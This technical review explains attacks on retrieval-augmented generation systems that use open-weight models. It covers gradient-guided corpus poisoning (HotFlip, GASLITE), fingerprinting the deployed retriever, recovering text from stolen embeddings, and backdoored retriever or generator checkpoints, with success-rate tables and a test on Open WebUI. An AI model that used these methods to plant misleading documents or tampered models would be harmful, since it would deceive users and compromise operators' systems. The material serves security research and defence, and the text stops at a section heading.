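# White-box attacks on RAG systems built from open-weight retrievers and generators

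## The parts of a RAG system and what public weights give an attacker

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from the results. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a 2020 proposal by Facebook's AI research group. RAG reduces language models' tendency to produce fluent falsehoods and the problem of their knowledge going out of date.

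A RAG system has three main parts: a corpus of documents, a retriever, and a generator. The retriever is a neural network that turns text into numbers so that software can rank documents by their similarity to a question. The generator is a language model that uses the top-ranked documents to answer the question. Developers publish the weights of many retrievers and generators, so an outsider can often get an exact copy of the networks in someone else's system. With that copy, an attacker can craft documents that the system will rank highly and repeat. The attacker can also alter the copy and publish it, hoping that others will install it.

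### One question, from start to finish

*Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a company's assistant for the customer support email address.

Long before the customer typed anything, the operator's software cut every document into chunks, and the retriever converted each chunk into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Texts with similar meanings get nearby coordinates. Chunk size is configurable, and *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) reports a default of 1,000 characters with a 100-character overlap in version 0.9.6 of Open WebUI, a popular open-source chat application.

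When the question arrives, the same retriever embeds it, and the software compares the new vector with the stored ones and selects the *k* most similar chunks. *k* is small; it was three in the Open WebUI set-up that Garra and colleagues tested. The application pastes those chunks into a template and puts the result in front of the question. Open WebUI's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* page documents this step. The generator then reads the whole text and replies. If one of the three chunks gives a false address and the generator repeats it, the customer writes to the attacker.

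A planted document must meet two conditions, as Mu and colleagues describe. To meet the retrieval condition, it must score high enough to reach the top *k*. To meet the generation condition, it must override what the generator learned in training once it is in the prompt.

In many deployments, a language model may first rewrite the question into one or more search queries, and after the search a second model, called a reranker, may reorder the retrieved chunks. A reranker processes the question and a chunk together, which is more accurate than comparing vectors computed separately but much slower. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the retriever supplies about 50 documents and the reranker picks three or five. Both steps can make the real system's results differ from what an attacker computes on their own machine.

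Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, compress the last stage into one line:

*y* = *F*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D*), *P*)

Here *q* is the question, *D* the corpus, *R*(*q*, *D*) the set of retrieved chunks, *P* the operator's instructions, *F* the generator and *y* the answer. The operator writes *P* and the user writes *q*. Anyone who can add a document to *D* can also get text into the generator's input, through *R*(*q*, *D*).

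### The scoring rule

Retrieval comes down to one number for each pair of question and document:

*s*(*q*, *d*) = sim(*f*(*q*), *g*(*d*))

The function *f* turns the question into a vector, *g* does the same for the document, and sim measures how alike the two vectors are. As *MIRAGE* (2025) notes, some retrievers have separate encoders for questions and documents, while others use a single one for both, in which case *f* and *g* are the same function. (There is a halfway case. Some single models expect one prefix on questions and another on stored text, so the weights are shared but the two functions still differ slightly.)

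The two most common choices of sim are the dot product and cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths, so it depends only on the angle. Suppose the question has the vector (1, 0), document A also has (1, 0), and document B has (3, 4). A has the higher cosine similarity (1.0 against 0.6), but B has the higher dot product (3 against 1) because its vector is five times as long. When a retriever gives all its vectors the same length, the two measures produce the same ranking.

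An attacker can exploit a dot-product retriever through the length of a passage's vector as well as its direction. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025) compared nine popular retrievers and found the dot-product models more vulnerable to crafted passages than the cosine ones. The passages that succeeded against the dot-product models often had abnormally long vectors. This evidence is a correlation across a handful of models, and Ben-Tov and Sharif don't explain why some dot-product models resist the lengthening better than others.

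### What it means to hold the weights

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and an open-weight model is one whose checkpoint anyone can download. Papers often call these models "open-source", but this overstates what developers release. Liu and colleagues point out that a retriever's developers typically do not release its training data.

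An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute anything the model computes, as often as they like. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Definitions of white-box access vary. The attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge, including the training data, and uses "gray-box" for those who know the parameters but not the data. RAG papers use "white-box" more loosely. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the embedding model and can compute gradients through it. This looser definition is more useful for open-weight models, because computing gradients requires the weights but not the training data.

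For each number that enters a calculation, a gradient gives the direction and rate at which the result would change if that number changed slightly. An attacker who wants a passage to score higher for a certain question can use the retriever's gradient to estimate which replacement word-pieces would raise the score most at each position. The estimate is only a guide, because word-pieces can't change slightly and have to be swapped whole, so the attacker runs the model again to check the promising swaps. This is still far better than guessing, since a text of 100 word-pieces allows about three million single swaps with a vocabulary of 30,000.

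Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small, specialised set of examples. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. This takes fewer computing resources than fine-tuning the whole model, and anyone can share the adapter as a separate file and attach it to the same base model. LoRA, the most common method, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a model and that appears only on certain inputs. The word, phrase, topic or question that sets it off is called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can perform normally on every test that doesn't contain the trigger.

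Tran and colleagues also use "backdoor" for planted documents that the retriever returns only when a question contains a trigger. These attacks change no weights, so for most purposes, especially defence, they belong with corpus poisoning, the planting of crafted documents.

### Using a copy and altering a checkpoint

Public weights serve attackers in two ways that have little in common beyond the download.

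In the first case, the attacker computes on an exact copy of the model and changes only documents. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker has the retriever's weights and can insert passages into the corpus, but cannot read the corpus or touch the deployed model or its training. Because the copy is exact, a passage gets the same score on the attacker's machine as on the victim's. The attacker can therefore test thousands of versions without leaving a trace in the victim's logs.

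In the second kind of attack, the attacker changes the weights and must get the victim to deploy the result. Liu and colleagues describe a supply-chain version, in which the attacker downloads a public retriever, edits it so that chosen questions retrieve chosen passages, republishes it on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, and waits for others to use it. They also count insiders as attackers, such as someone who tampers with a company's model-update process, or an e-commerce platform that alters its own retriever to favour certain products.

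An attacker who downloads a model can edit that copy, but the edits do not affect the copy running on a victim's server unless someone installs the edited file there.

The term "white-box" probably causes some of the confusion, since it suggests that the attacker has access to the inside of the victim's system. *TriShieldRAG* describes the white-box setting as requiring "a level of system access far beyond what a black-box attacker needs". This is true when the retriever is secret, but the only system access an attacker needs against an open-weight retriever is the ability to plant a document, which the black-box attacker in the same study also has. The white-box attacker also needs to know the model's name and download its weights. NIST avoids this confusion by treating knowledge of a model and control over it as separate dimensions.

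*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, separates poisoning, in which the corrupted evidence stays in the knowledge base until someone finds and removes it, from attacks that compromise the embedding or ranking model. Defenders need to check both the documents and the models, because an operator who vets every document may still be running a retriever that has been tampered with, and verifying the retriever won't stop it from ranking a well-crafted malicious document first.

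An exact copy of the retriever does not include the corpus, so the attacker does not know how well the competing documents score. The attacker also cannot tell from the copy whether the operator rewrites questions or uses a reranker.

### What each attack needs besides the weights

NIST sorts the harms of attacks on machine learning into violations of integrity, privacy and availability. In a RAG system, these are wrong answers, leaked text, and a service that slows down, stops or becomes more expensive to run.

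| Attack | What the weights contribute | What else the attacker needs | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting documents that rank first | Gradients of the retriever | Write access to the corpus | Correctness |
| Planting documents that also steer the answer | Gradients of the retriever and the generator | Write access to the corpus | Correctness |
| Planting documents computed on a surrogate, a stand-in for an unknown or unavailable model | Gradients of the surrogate | Write access to the corpus, and enough likeness between the two models | Correctness |
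| Recovering text from embeddings | Unlimited private use of the encoder | Stolen vectors | Confidentiality |
| Altering a retriever | A starting point for editing or fine-tuning | Adoption of the altered checkpoint, and passages to promote, whether planted or already in the corpus | Correctness |
| Altering a generator so that it leaks retrieved documents | A starting point for fine-tuning | Adoption of the altered checkpoint or adapter, and query access to enter the trigger | Confidentiality |
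| Overloading or blocking the service | Helpful but not essential | Query access or write access to the corpus | Cost and availability |
| Identifying the deployed retriever | Predictions of how each candidate would behave | Query access | Confidentiality of the system's design |

Write access is hard to get for a sealed archive of company contracts, but many systems use much more open corpora. Ben-Tov and Sharif list Wikipedia, Reddit comments, open-source documentation and customer-service records among the texts that feed retrieval systems, and an outsider can write to all of these. This list doesn't establish how many real deployments are open in this way, and *ToxicRAG* (2026), which presents its own poisoning attack, explicitly leaves that question outside its evaluation.

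ToxicRAG also shows that an attacker can poison a RAG system without the retriever's weights. The attacker uses their own language model to write one document per target question, and uses neither the parameters nor the name of the victim's embedding model. Tran and colleagues' catalogue likewise lists both black-box and white-box attacks for most kinds of poisoning. Because poisoning is possible without public weights, their contribution has to be measured as an increase over what black-box attackers already achieve.

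Public weights can help an attacker recover text from stolen embeddings. Because embeddings look like meaningless numbers, operators may guard them less carefully than the text they came from. Raelijohn and colleagues reviewed the published methods for turning embeddings back into text and found that every one needs either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts paired with their vectors. When the model is public, anyone who knows which one the system uses already has access to it.

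Damage to availability gets less attention than wrong answers, but *InceptionRAG* (2026) lists denial of service among the established aims of attacks on RAG. NIST describes "energy-latency" attacks, which increase a model's computing time or power use and require only the ability to send queries.

### Why operators choose open retrievers, and how defaults give them away

The reasons to use an open retriever are mostly practical. Adobe's product documentation page *All-Mini LM (local) embedding model configuration options* (2026) recommends a small local model for customers whose policies rule out sending text to a cloud service. The model needs no API key or external embedding service, keeps the data on the server, and responds quickly. It also has no per-request fee, which matters when a corpus holds millions of chunks and the operator has to re-embed them all after every change of model.

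Operators don't give up much quality by using open retrievers. In September 2025, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that seven of the top ten retrievers on the public MTEB leaderboard, which ranks embedding models on standard tests, were open. Open software for building the rest of the system is also plentiful. Liu and colleagues counted 4,463 public GitHub repositories under the RAG topic in June 2026.

Few operators appear to deliberate over which embedding model to use, because the software comes with a default. Chroma, a database for storing and searching embeddings, uses the open model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 unless the developer specifies another, and it downloads the model automatically and runs it locally, according to Chroma's *Embedding Functions* page. Open WebUI comes with the same model, which Ben-Tov and Sharif used to compute the documents for their test of that application. A Michigan State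 University guide (2025) for users of its computing cluster lists it as the preloaded model and explains how to switch to another. An older copy of Open WebUI's *Environment Variable Configuration* reference gives the default embedding model, the default *k* and the full text of the prompt template on one public page.

An attacker who works out that a company runs Open WebUI can make a good first guess that its retriever uses the default embedding model. That guess tends to stay good because operators have a strong reason to keep the default. Embeddings from different models are incompatible, so changing the model means having the software delete the old vectors and extract, chunk and embed every document again.

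### How an attacker learns which model is deployed

An operator could change the default without telling anyone, but tests by two groups suggest that this secrecy provides very little protection.

In the method of Raelijohn and colleagues, the attacker sends a question to the victim's system and runs the same question through each candidate model over the same corpus. The attacker then compares the returned documents using the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents two result sets share divided by the number of distinct documents across the two. If each set holds three documents and they share two, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. The attacker eliminates any candidate that scores below 1 on any question. Carefully chosen queries, including some that are not proper questions, eliminate candidates faster than ordinary ones, and some still work when the system has a reranker. The method assumes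 that the corpus is public and that the true model is among the candidates.

An earlier comparison of embedding models, cited by Raelijohn and colleagues, helps explain why this works even though competing retrievers train on overlapping data toward similar goals. Models with very similar internal representations can still return largely different documents when the system shows only the top ten, because they place roughly the same documents near a query but rank the closest ones differently.

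Garra and colleagues dropped both assumptions. They deployed 53 retrievers in turn but gave the attacker a list of only 19, so the correct answer for the other 34 was "none of these". The difficulty of the task depended on what the system displayed.

When the results were ranked, twenty ordinary questions were enough to identify every retriever correctly from the top two passages for each question, and one question was enough from the top ten. When the order was hidden, twenty unrelated questions gave at most 58% accuracy, even with 50 passages visible. But an attacker who asked twenty questions about one subject could still reach about 95% with five or more passages visible, because those questions forced each retriever to choose among many passages of nearly equal relevance, which is where models differ.

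The retriever is hardest to identify when a chatbot shows only its answer. For this case, Garra and colleagues used the open weights of each candidate retriever to compute queries that ask about one topic but include extra text that pulls retrieval toward an unrelated one. The extra text works only on the retriever it was computed for, so if the answer drifts to the unrelated topic, the attacker has identified the retriever. On average, 90.4 of the top 100 passages concerned the unrelated topic in the matching retriever, compared with 3.8 in the others. With 190 queries in total, the method correctly identified 49 of 53 retrievers (92.5%).

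That percentage slightly overstates how well the method works, because 34 of the 53 targets were off the list and an attacker who always answered "none of these" would score 64%. Garra and colleagues break down the errors for their most realistic test, a full Open WebUI installation with query rewriting and a reranker switched on. The attacker scored 83% overall, correctly naming 16 of the 19 listed models and wrongly claiming to recognise six of the 34 unlisted ones. Query rewriting caused most of the loss in accuracy by garbling some of the computed text before it reached the retriever, while the reranker made almost no difference.

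Some of the mistakes were near misses, such as mistaking one version of the Nomic embedding model for its successor. That error would leave an attacker with a closely related model instead of an exact copy of the deployed retriever. The attacker also had to know one topic that the corpus covered, which is easy for a public help desk but harder for a private archive. Even so, Garra and colleagues' advice that system designers should not treat the model's identity as a secret looks sound for systems that search by embeddings alone. They did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search, where the results depend on more than one ranking method.

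## Writing documents that a public retriever will rank first

An attacker with the retriever's weights can compute the score of any text, but cannot try every possible text. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, calculate that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads) allows about 10¹³⁵ texts of 30 tokens. Most published attacks narrow the search with HotFlip, a method introduced in 2018 to fool text classifiers, which uses gradients to find promising token swaps.

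### One average vector as the target

An attacker rarely knows the exact words a user will type. The customer who wants a support address could phrase the question in dozens of ways. The attacker therefore collects or invents a sample of *n* likely questions and looks for the document *d* with the highest average score across them. When the retriever scores by dot product, that average simplifies:

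(1/*n*) Σ *f*(*q*ᵢ) · *g*(*d*) = *q̄* · *g*(*d*)

Here *q̄* is the average of the *n* question vectors. The attacker computes it once and then needs only one comparison per candidate text, however large the sample is. The same formula holds for cosine retrievers once every vector has length 1. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) cut the time to produce one 50-token document from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware by averaging the question vectors and processing them in batches (*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*).

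The attacker wants a passage to score higher than the *k*-th best genuine passage for each question, but can't read the corpus, so maximises similarity to *q̄* as a proxy. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this proxy while optimising a passage, and found that the share of questions for which the passage reached the top ten rose with its similarity to *q̄*.

### Choosing a replacement token

HotFlip starts from an existing text and improves it one token at a time. Each token enters the retriever as a vector *e* from a lookup table. Let ∇*s* be the gradient of the score *s* with respect to *e*. If the attacker replaces the token with another whose vector is *e*′, the score changes by approximately

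Δ*s* ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · ∇*s*

This first-order estimate treats the score as linear near the current text. Since *e* is the same for every candidate, the attacker can rank the whole vocabulary by *e*′ · ∇*s* with a single matrix multiplication. The attacker then runs the retriever on the best-ranked candidates, keeps the swap that raises the true score most, and moves to another position. If no candidate raises it, the text stays the same. In their 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues tried 100 candidates per step for up to 5,000 steps.

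Su and colleagues measured the estimate's accuracy by comparing its rankings with the true effect of each swap. It ranked the best token first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. The estimate works as a filter that reduces tens of thousands of tokens to about a hundred.

### A worked example

In a toy retriever with two-number vectors, a document's vector is the average of its token vectors, which is called mean pooling. Many real retrievers also use mean pooling, but only after a dozen or so layers have mixed information between the tokens. Suppose the target is *q̄* = (0.6, 0.8) and the document has four tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their average is (0.75, 0.25), and its dot product with *q̄* is 0.65.

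Each token contributes a quarter of the average, so the gradient for every token is *q̄*/4 = (0.15, 0.2). Replacing one (1, 0) with (0, 1) should therefore change the score by (−1, 1) · (0.15, 0.2) = 0.05. The new average is (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.70, as estimated. The estimate is exact here because the toy model is linear. In a real retriever, it is only approximate because a new token also changes how the model processes its neighbours.

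Now suppose the vocabulary also contains a token with the vector (3, 4), which points in the same direction as *q̄* but is five times as long. The estimated gain is (2, 4) · (0.15, 0.2) = 1.10, and the score rises to 1.75.

| Document | Average vector | Dot product with *q̄* | Cosine with *q̄* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One (1, 0) replaced with (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.99 |
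| One (1, 0) replaced with (3, 4) | (1.25, 1.25) | 1.75 | 0.99 |

The embeddings of the two edited documents point in the same direction, so a cosine retriever would rank them equally. A dot-product retriever scores one 2.5 times as high as the other because its embedding is 2.5 times as long. This effect is called norm inflation, since a vector's length is its norm.

Norm inflation also occurs in real models. Ben-Tov and Sharif crafted a passage for a question about the name of a film cowboy's horse and scored it with Contriever-MS, a dot-product retriever. The best genuine passage scored 1.97. The question scored 2.36 against itself. The crafted passage scored 4.29, so by this measure it matched the question much better than the question's own text did. When the Li and colleagues who reproduced HotFlip measured the vectors directly, crafted passages for the closely related Contriever had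 an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. For Dragon+, another dot-product retriever, the figures were 70.87 and 65.65, and Dragon+ was also harder to attack. (An abnormal length can give a passage away to a filter, although an attacker who expects the filter can trade some success for a shorter vector.)

### Why attackers cluster the questions

One document can't be close to questions whose vectors point in very different directions. If two question vectors are at a right angle, the best compromise is a document vector midway between them, which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each. Genuine passages may well score higher. With two documents, the attacker can aim one at each question without this loss of similarity.

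An attacker who can insert several documents therefore splits the sample of questions into that many groups and writes one document for the average of each group. Attackers usually make the split with *k*-means, an algorithm that clusters nearby vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif proved that finding the best possible split is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. Among the methods they compared, *k*-means generally did best, even against those that needed access to the corpus, though one of these did slightly better for some models when the attacker had few documents.

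### The first broad attacks

Early attacks on neural retrievers raised a passage's rank for a single question or a small set of questions. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used HotFlip and clustering to target questions the attacker had never seen. They optimised 50-token passages on a dataset's training questions, added them to its corpus, and counted how many held-out test questions led the retriever to return at least one of these passages in the top 20.

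On Natural Questions, a dataset with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, a single crafted passage reached the top 20 for 84% of test questions when the retriever was Contriever, which was trained without labelled question–passage pairs. Retrievers trained on labelled pairs were harder to attack. Fifty passages reached the top 20 for 19–34% of questions on two versions of DPR and on ANCE, and it took 500 to reach it for at least half of the questions on every model. Passages made for Contriever had no effect on BM25, a keyword-ranking formula that has no embeddings to exploit.

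Most of these passages were gibberish. When Zhong and colleagues made each one begin with a fixed piece of misinformation, the success rate of ten passages against Contriever dropped from 98% to 60%. Any attacker who wants to mislead a reader or a generator has to give up some retrieval success, because the text that carries the false claim can't be used to raise the score.

### GASLITE and three levels of knowledge

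Ben-Tov and Sharif built that constraint into their attack, GASLITE. Each passage starts with the attacker's message, which never changes, followed by 100 tokens that the algorithm optimises toward *q̄*. The search improves on the HotFlip scheme. It makes several swaps for each gradient computation, which saves time, and averages the gradient over random variations of the text, which makes the estimate less dependent on the exact current wording.

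The remaining improvement deals with a problem that earlier attacks did not account for. The victim's software splits the planted text into tokens again, sometimes in different places, so a token sequence that scores highly on the attacker's machine can become a different sequence on the victim's. GASLITE converts each candidate to text and back to tokens, and discards it if the tokens change. In a test on one retriever, removing any one of the three improvements lowered the success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points.

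The main experiments tested nine retrievers on MS MARCO, a dataset of real search queries and 8.8 million web passages. Producing one attack passage took roughly an hour or less on a consumer graphics card. The attacker had one of three levels of knowledge about the questions.

At the first level, the attacker knows the exact question. Ben-Tov and Sharif wrote one passage for each of 50 questions, combining the attacker's message with optimised text, and the passage ranked first for every question on all nine retrievers. The message alone never reached the top ten. An attacker without access to the weights can instead paste the question after the message. Depending on the retriever, this reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of questions and ranked first for 6% to 84%, compared with 100% for the optimised passages.

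At the second level, the attacker knows the subject of the questions but not their wording. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested eight subjects, including Harry Potter, vaccines, mortgages and Boston. They gave the attacker half of the dataset's questions on each subject and measured success on the other half. Ten passages, about one millionth of the corpus, reached the top ten for more than 50% of the unseen questions on six of the nine retrievers.

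Access to the weights matters far more here. Pasting in sample questions succeeded about 1% of the time on average, the earlier HotFlip attack 16%, and GASLITE just over 60%. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried a more sophisticated attack without gradients, in which a language model summarised the best genuine results for the sample questions and the attacker appended the summary to the message. Against the retriever E5, this attack succeeded on 18% of questions about Harry Potter and 2% of questions about mortgages, compared with 81% and 72% for GASLITE.

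An attacker may be able to use invented questions instead of a sample of real ones. When a language model wrote about 250 questions per subject from three examples, the attack sometimes did about as well as with real questions.

At the third level the attacker knows almost nothing and targets every question that anyone might ask. Given 25,000 assorted questions as a sample and 100 passages to insert, GASLITE did poorly on most retrievers:

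| Retriever | Scoring | One subject, 10 passages | Any question, 100 passages | Any question, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 100% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | Cosine | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| Multi-QA MPNet | Dot product | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
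| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| All-MPNet | Cosine | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

All figures are top-10 appearance rates on unseen questions. The last column gives the hypothetical rate for an attacker who could insert vectors directly at the centre of each cluster of questions instead of writing text.

The last two columns show whether a broad attack is limited by how many questions ideal vectors could catch or by the difficulty of finding text that produces those vectors. Against MiniLM, even ideally placed vectors would catch only 1.3% of questions, so a better search for text would gain the attacker almost nothing. Against Arctic, ideal vectors would catch 81%, but GASLITE's text caught 19%. Arctic's apparent resistance to broad attacks therefore comes mostly from the difficulty of finding effective text, and a better algorithm could remove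 much of it.

### Attacks on a real application and a crowded market

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested the passages in working software. They installed Open WebUI with its default retriever, MiniLM, one of the more resistant models in the table, and uploaded the seven Harry Potter books as the corpus. They then inserted ten passages at random positions in the first book. They had already computed these passages from MS MARCO questions about Harry Potter, and each contained an insulting opinion of the character. When Open WebUI split the poisoned book into chunks, it often merged a crafted passage with the surrounding story.

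The test used 20 questions about how the books portray Harry. For 65% of the questions, the three retrieved chunks included at least one crafted passage, compared with 5% when the opinion was planted without optimised text. The generator, GPT-4o-mini, gave a negative view of Harry in 35% of its answers, and in none with the clean corpus or the unoptimised opinion.

The test used few questions, so these percentages correspond to only 13 retrievals and 7 changed answers. The retrieval rate is higher than MiniLM's average in the main experiments, even though the list was shorter. The attacker's text probably had less competition, since a novel contains few passages that directly answer a question such as whether its hero is egotistical. Still, the attacker needed neither the books nor the users' questions, and had not adjusted the text to the generator.

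In another test, Ben-Tov and Sharif promoted an invented phone brand in the full MS MARCO corpus. To provide strong competition, they added 200 passages advertising rival phones, some written as direct answers to shoppers' questions. Ten ordinary advertisements for the invented brand never reached the top ten results, but ten optimised ones did for 76% of unseen questions about buying a phone. Passages mentioning the iPhone, which appeared in more than 100,000 documents, reached the top ten about as often.

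### Much lower rates on newer retrievers

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues reported results that look far less alarming in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (April 2026). They attacked eight retrievers, six of them built from large language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used HotFlip to write 50 documents of 50 tokens each, then counted the test questions for which a retriever ranked at least one of them in the top 20. They tested on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and also on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

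| Retriever | Parameters | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS | 0.11 billion | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.56 billion | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 7 billion | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
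| GTE | 7 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The GASLITE results and the numbers in this table are both credible, but they measure different things. An operator could conclude from the GASLITE results that almost any open retriever is defenceless, or from this table that a modern one is nearly safe.

The 2026 study's success measure should have produced higher figures. It allowed the attacker fifty documents instead of ten and counted a place in the top 20 instead of the top ten. The documents also didn't have to carry a message. Something else must explain why the figures were lower.

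Much of it comes from the breadth of the target. The 2026 attack aimed at every question in a dataset, which resembles GASLITE's third level of knowledge. GASLITE's results also fall sharply when the target widens. Against E5, it reached 70% of questions on a single subject with ten passages, but under 10% of all questions with a hundred. Few real attackers would need such breadth. Someone who wants to send a company's customers to a false address, for example, cares about one narrow group of questions.

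An attack's success also depends on its optimiser. Li and colleagues describe their white-box setting as an upper bound on what an attack can achieve. That is fair as a description of the attacker's access to the model, but HotFlip isn't the strongest way to use that access. With a single passage aimed at a single subject, the earlier HotFlip attack reached an average of 0.2% of questions on GTR-T5, while GASLITE reached 17%. A near-zero rate under HotFlip can therefore mean either that no effective text exists or that HotFlip didn't find it. The zeros for GTE will remain ambiguous until someone attacks it with a better search method.

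GASLITE's main targets were also small retrievers, with about 110 million parameters or fewer, while most of those in the 2026 study were far larger. Similar names can obscure this difference. The "GTE" that scored 0% is gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GTE-ModernBERT, a much smaller model from the same series, and reached 53% of questions on a single subject.

Both groups attacked the smallest Qwen3 retriever, which has 0.6 billion parameters, so it offers the best comparison. GASLITE used ten passages to reach 43% of unseen questions on a subject, while HotFlip used fifty to reach 25% of all HotpotQA questions. The datasets differ, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause, but both results show that building a retriever from a modern language model isn't enough to protect it. At the first level of knowledge, GASLITE put its passage in the top ten for every known question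 on this model too.

Corpus size can distort comparisons even more than any of these factors. Su and colleagues tested attacks against random samples of 10,000 passages, where a single HotFlip passage was retrieved for about 66% of Natural Questions test questions on ANCE. Zhong and colleagues tested one passage on the same retriever against the full corpus of 2.7 million, and it was retrieved for 1%. A small random sample usually omits the passage that answers the question, so the crafted passage has little competition. The rate for a company archive of a few thousand chunks would fall somewhere in between, since the archive is small but presumably contains the answers to its users' questions.

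### The trouble with Contriever

Poisoning research often tests Contriever, and attacks on it succeed at or near 100% of the time in almost every experiment. This has led readers to overestimate how easy retrievers in general are to attack.

The model is unusual in several ways. Its dot-product scoring lets crafted passages grow very long vectors. The original version never trained on MS MARCO, and even crude tricks work against it. Pasting in the exact question put the attacker's passage in the top ten 96% of the time, the highest rate among the nine retrievers. The attacker may not need any questions at all. In the 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues aimed passages at the average of other passages, and reached over 80% of test questions on both versions of Contriever in two small corpora after adding documents equal to 0.01% of the corpus. In the smaller corpus, that is about one document.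 The same attack had minimal impact on both versions of DPR and on Dragon+. (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, developed another attack that needs no questions. It imitates the vector of an existing document while changing its words, and takes under two minutes per document.)

Zhong and colleagues reported that one passage was retrieved for 0.5% of Natural Questions test questions on Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO. The 2025 team ran the same code and got 48%, and they suspect a typing error in the original. Readers who relied on the earlier figure would have concluded that a little supervised training nearly eliminated the vulnerability.

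Much of the apparent difference between dot-product and cosine scoring also comes from Contriever. Without the two Contriever models, the dot-product retrievers in the GASLITE table average 58% on single subjects and the cosine retrievers 52%, and the two most vulnerable remaining models both use cosine. Dot-product scoring can help the attacker, but whether text can exploit it depends on the model. For an operator who runs the default MiniLM, that model's 38% on a subject and 100% on a known question are much better guides than any Contriever result.

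### Embedding geometry and model size

Cosine scoring removes any advantage from vector length, so something else must explain the differences in vulnerability among cosine retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif point to how each model spreads its vectors. In some models, the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so even two random texts have a high cosine similarity. E5 has this property, called anisotropy, while MiniLM largely doesn't, and E5 was consistently easier to attack. Across the models they tested, a single crafted passage succeeded more often when the average similarity between random texts was higher.

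The earlier example of two questions suggests a reason. When the question vectors are at a right angle, a vector midway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. When they are only 20 degrees apart, the cosine is 0.98. One passage can therefore be close to many questions if their vectors lie in a narrow cone. Ben-Tov and Sharif present this explanation as a hypothesis, and it can't be complete, because genuine passages lie in the same cone and also score highly.

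The 2026 study partly supports this. Leaving out Contriever, Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between crowding and poisoning success on MS MARCO (*r* = 0.91), but reported no comparable result for the other two datasets. With only seven retrievers in the comparison, one or two unusual models could produce a correlation that high. They also trained the smallest Qwen3 model to spread out its vectors. The average similarity between documents fell from 0.80 to 0.14 on a financial dataset with no loss of search quality, but the model became no more stable when users misspelled or rephrased their questions. Li and colleagues didn't report an attack with planted documents on the retrained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether spreading out the vectors makes poisoning harder.

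Within a single model family, larger retrievers seem harder to attack. HotFlip's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25% against the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever to 11% against the 8-billion one. The trend was similar on MS MARCO, but on Natural Questions the middle-sized model resisted the attack slightly better than the largest. The pattern doesn't hold across families. HotFlip succeeded on 44% of HotpotQA questions against Linq, which has 7 billion parameters, and on none against GTE, which is about the same size. GTE's developers haven't published the details of its training. Its design lets each token draw on the text both before and after it. Li and colleagues converted a small Qwen3 model to work the same way, but this didn't consistently make the model more stable when questions were reworded.

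Larger retrievers may also seem more robust partly because the attacks are not tuned for them. A HotFlip run with the same number of tokens and steps may make less progress on a larger network. GASLITE was less effective against Stella, a retriever with 1.5 billion parameters, where ten passages reached 20% of questions on a subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif had not tried to tune the attack for larger models, and they expect that figure to rise once someone does.

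## Optimising the same document against an open generator

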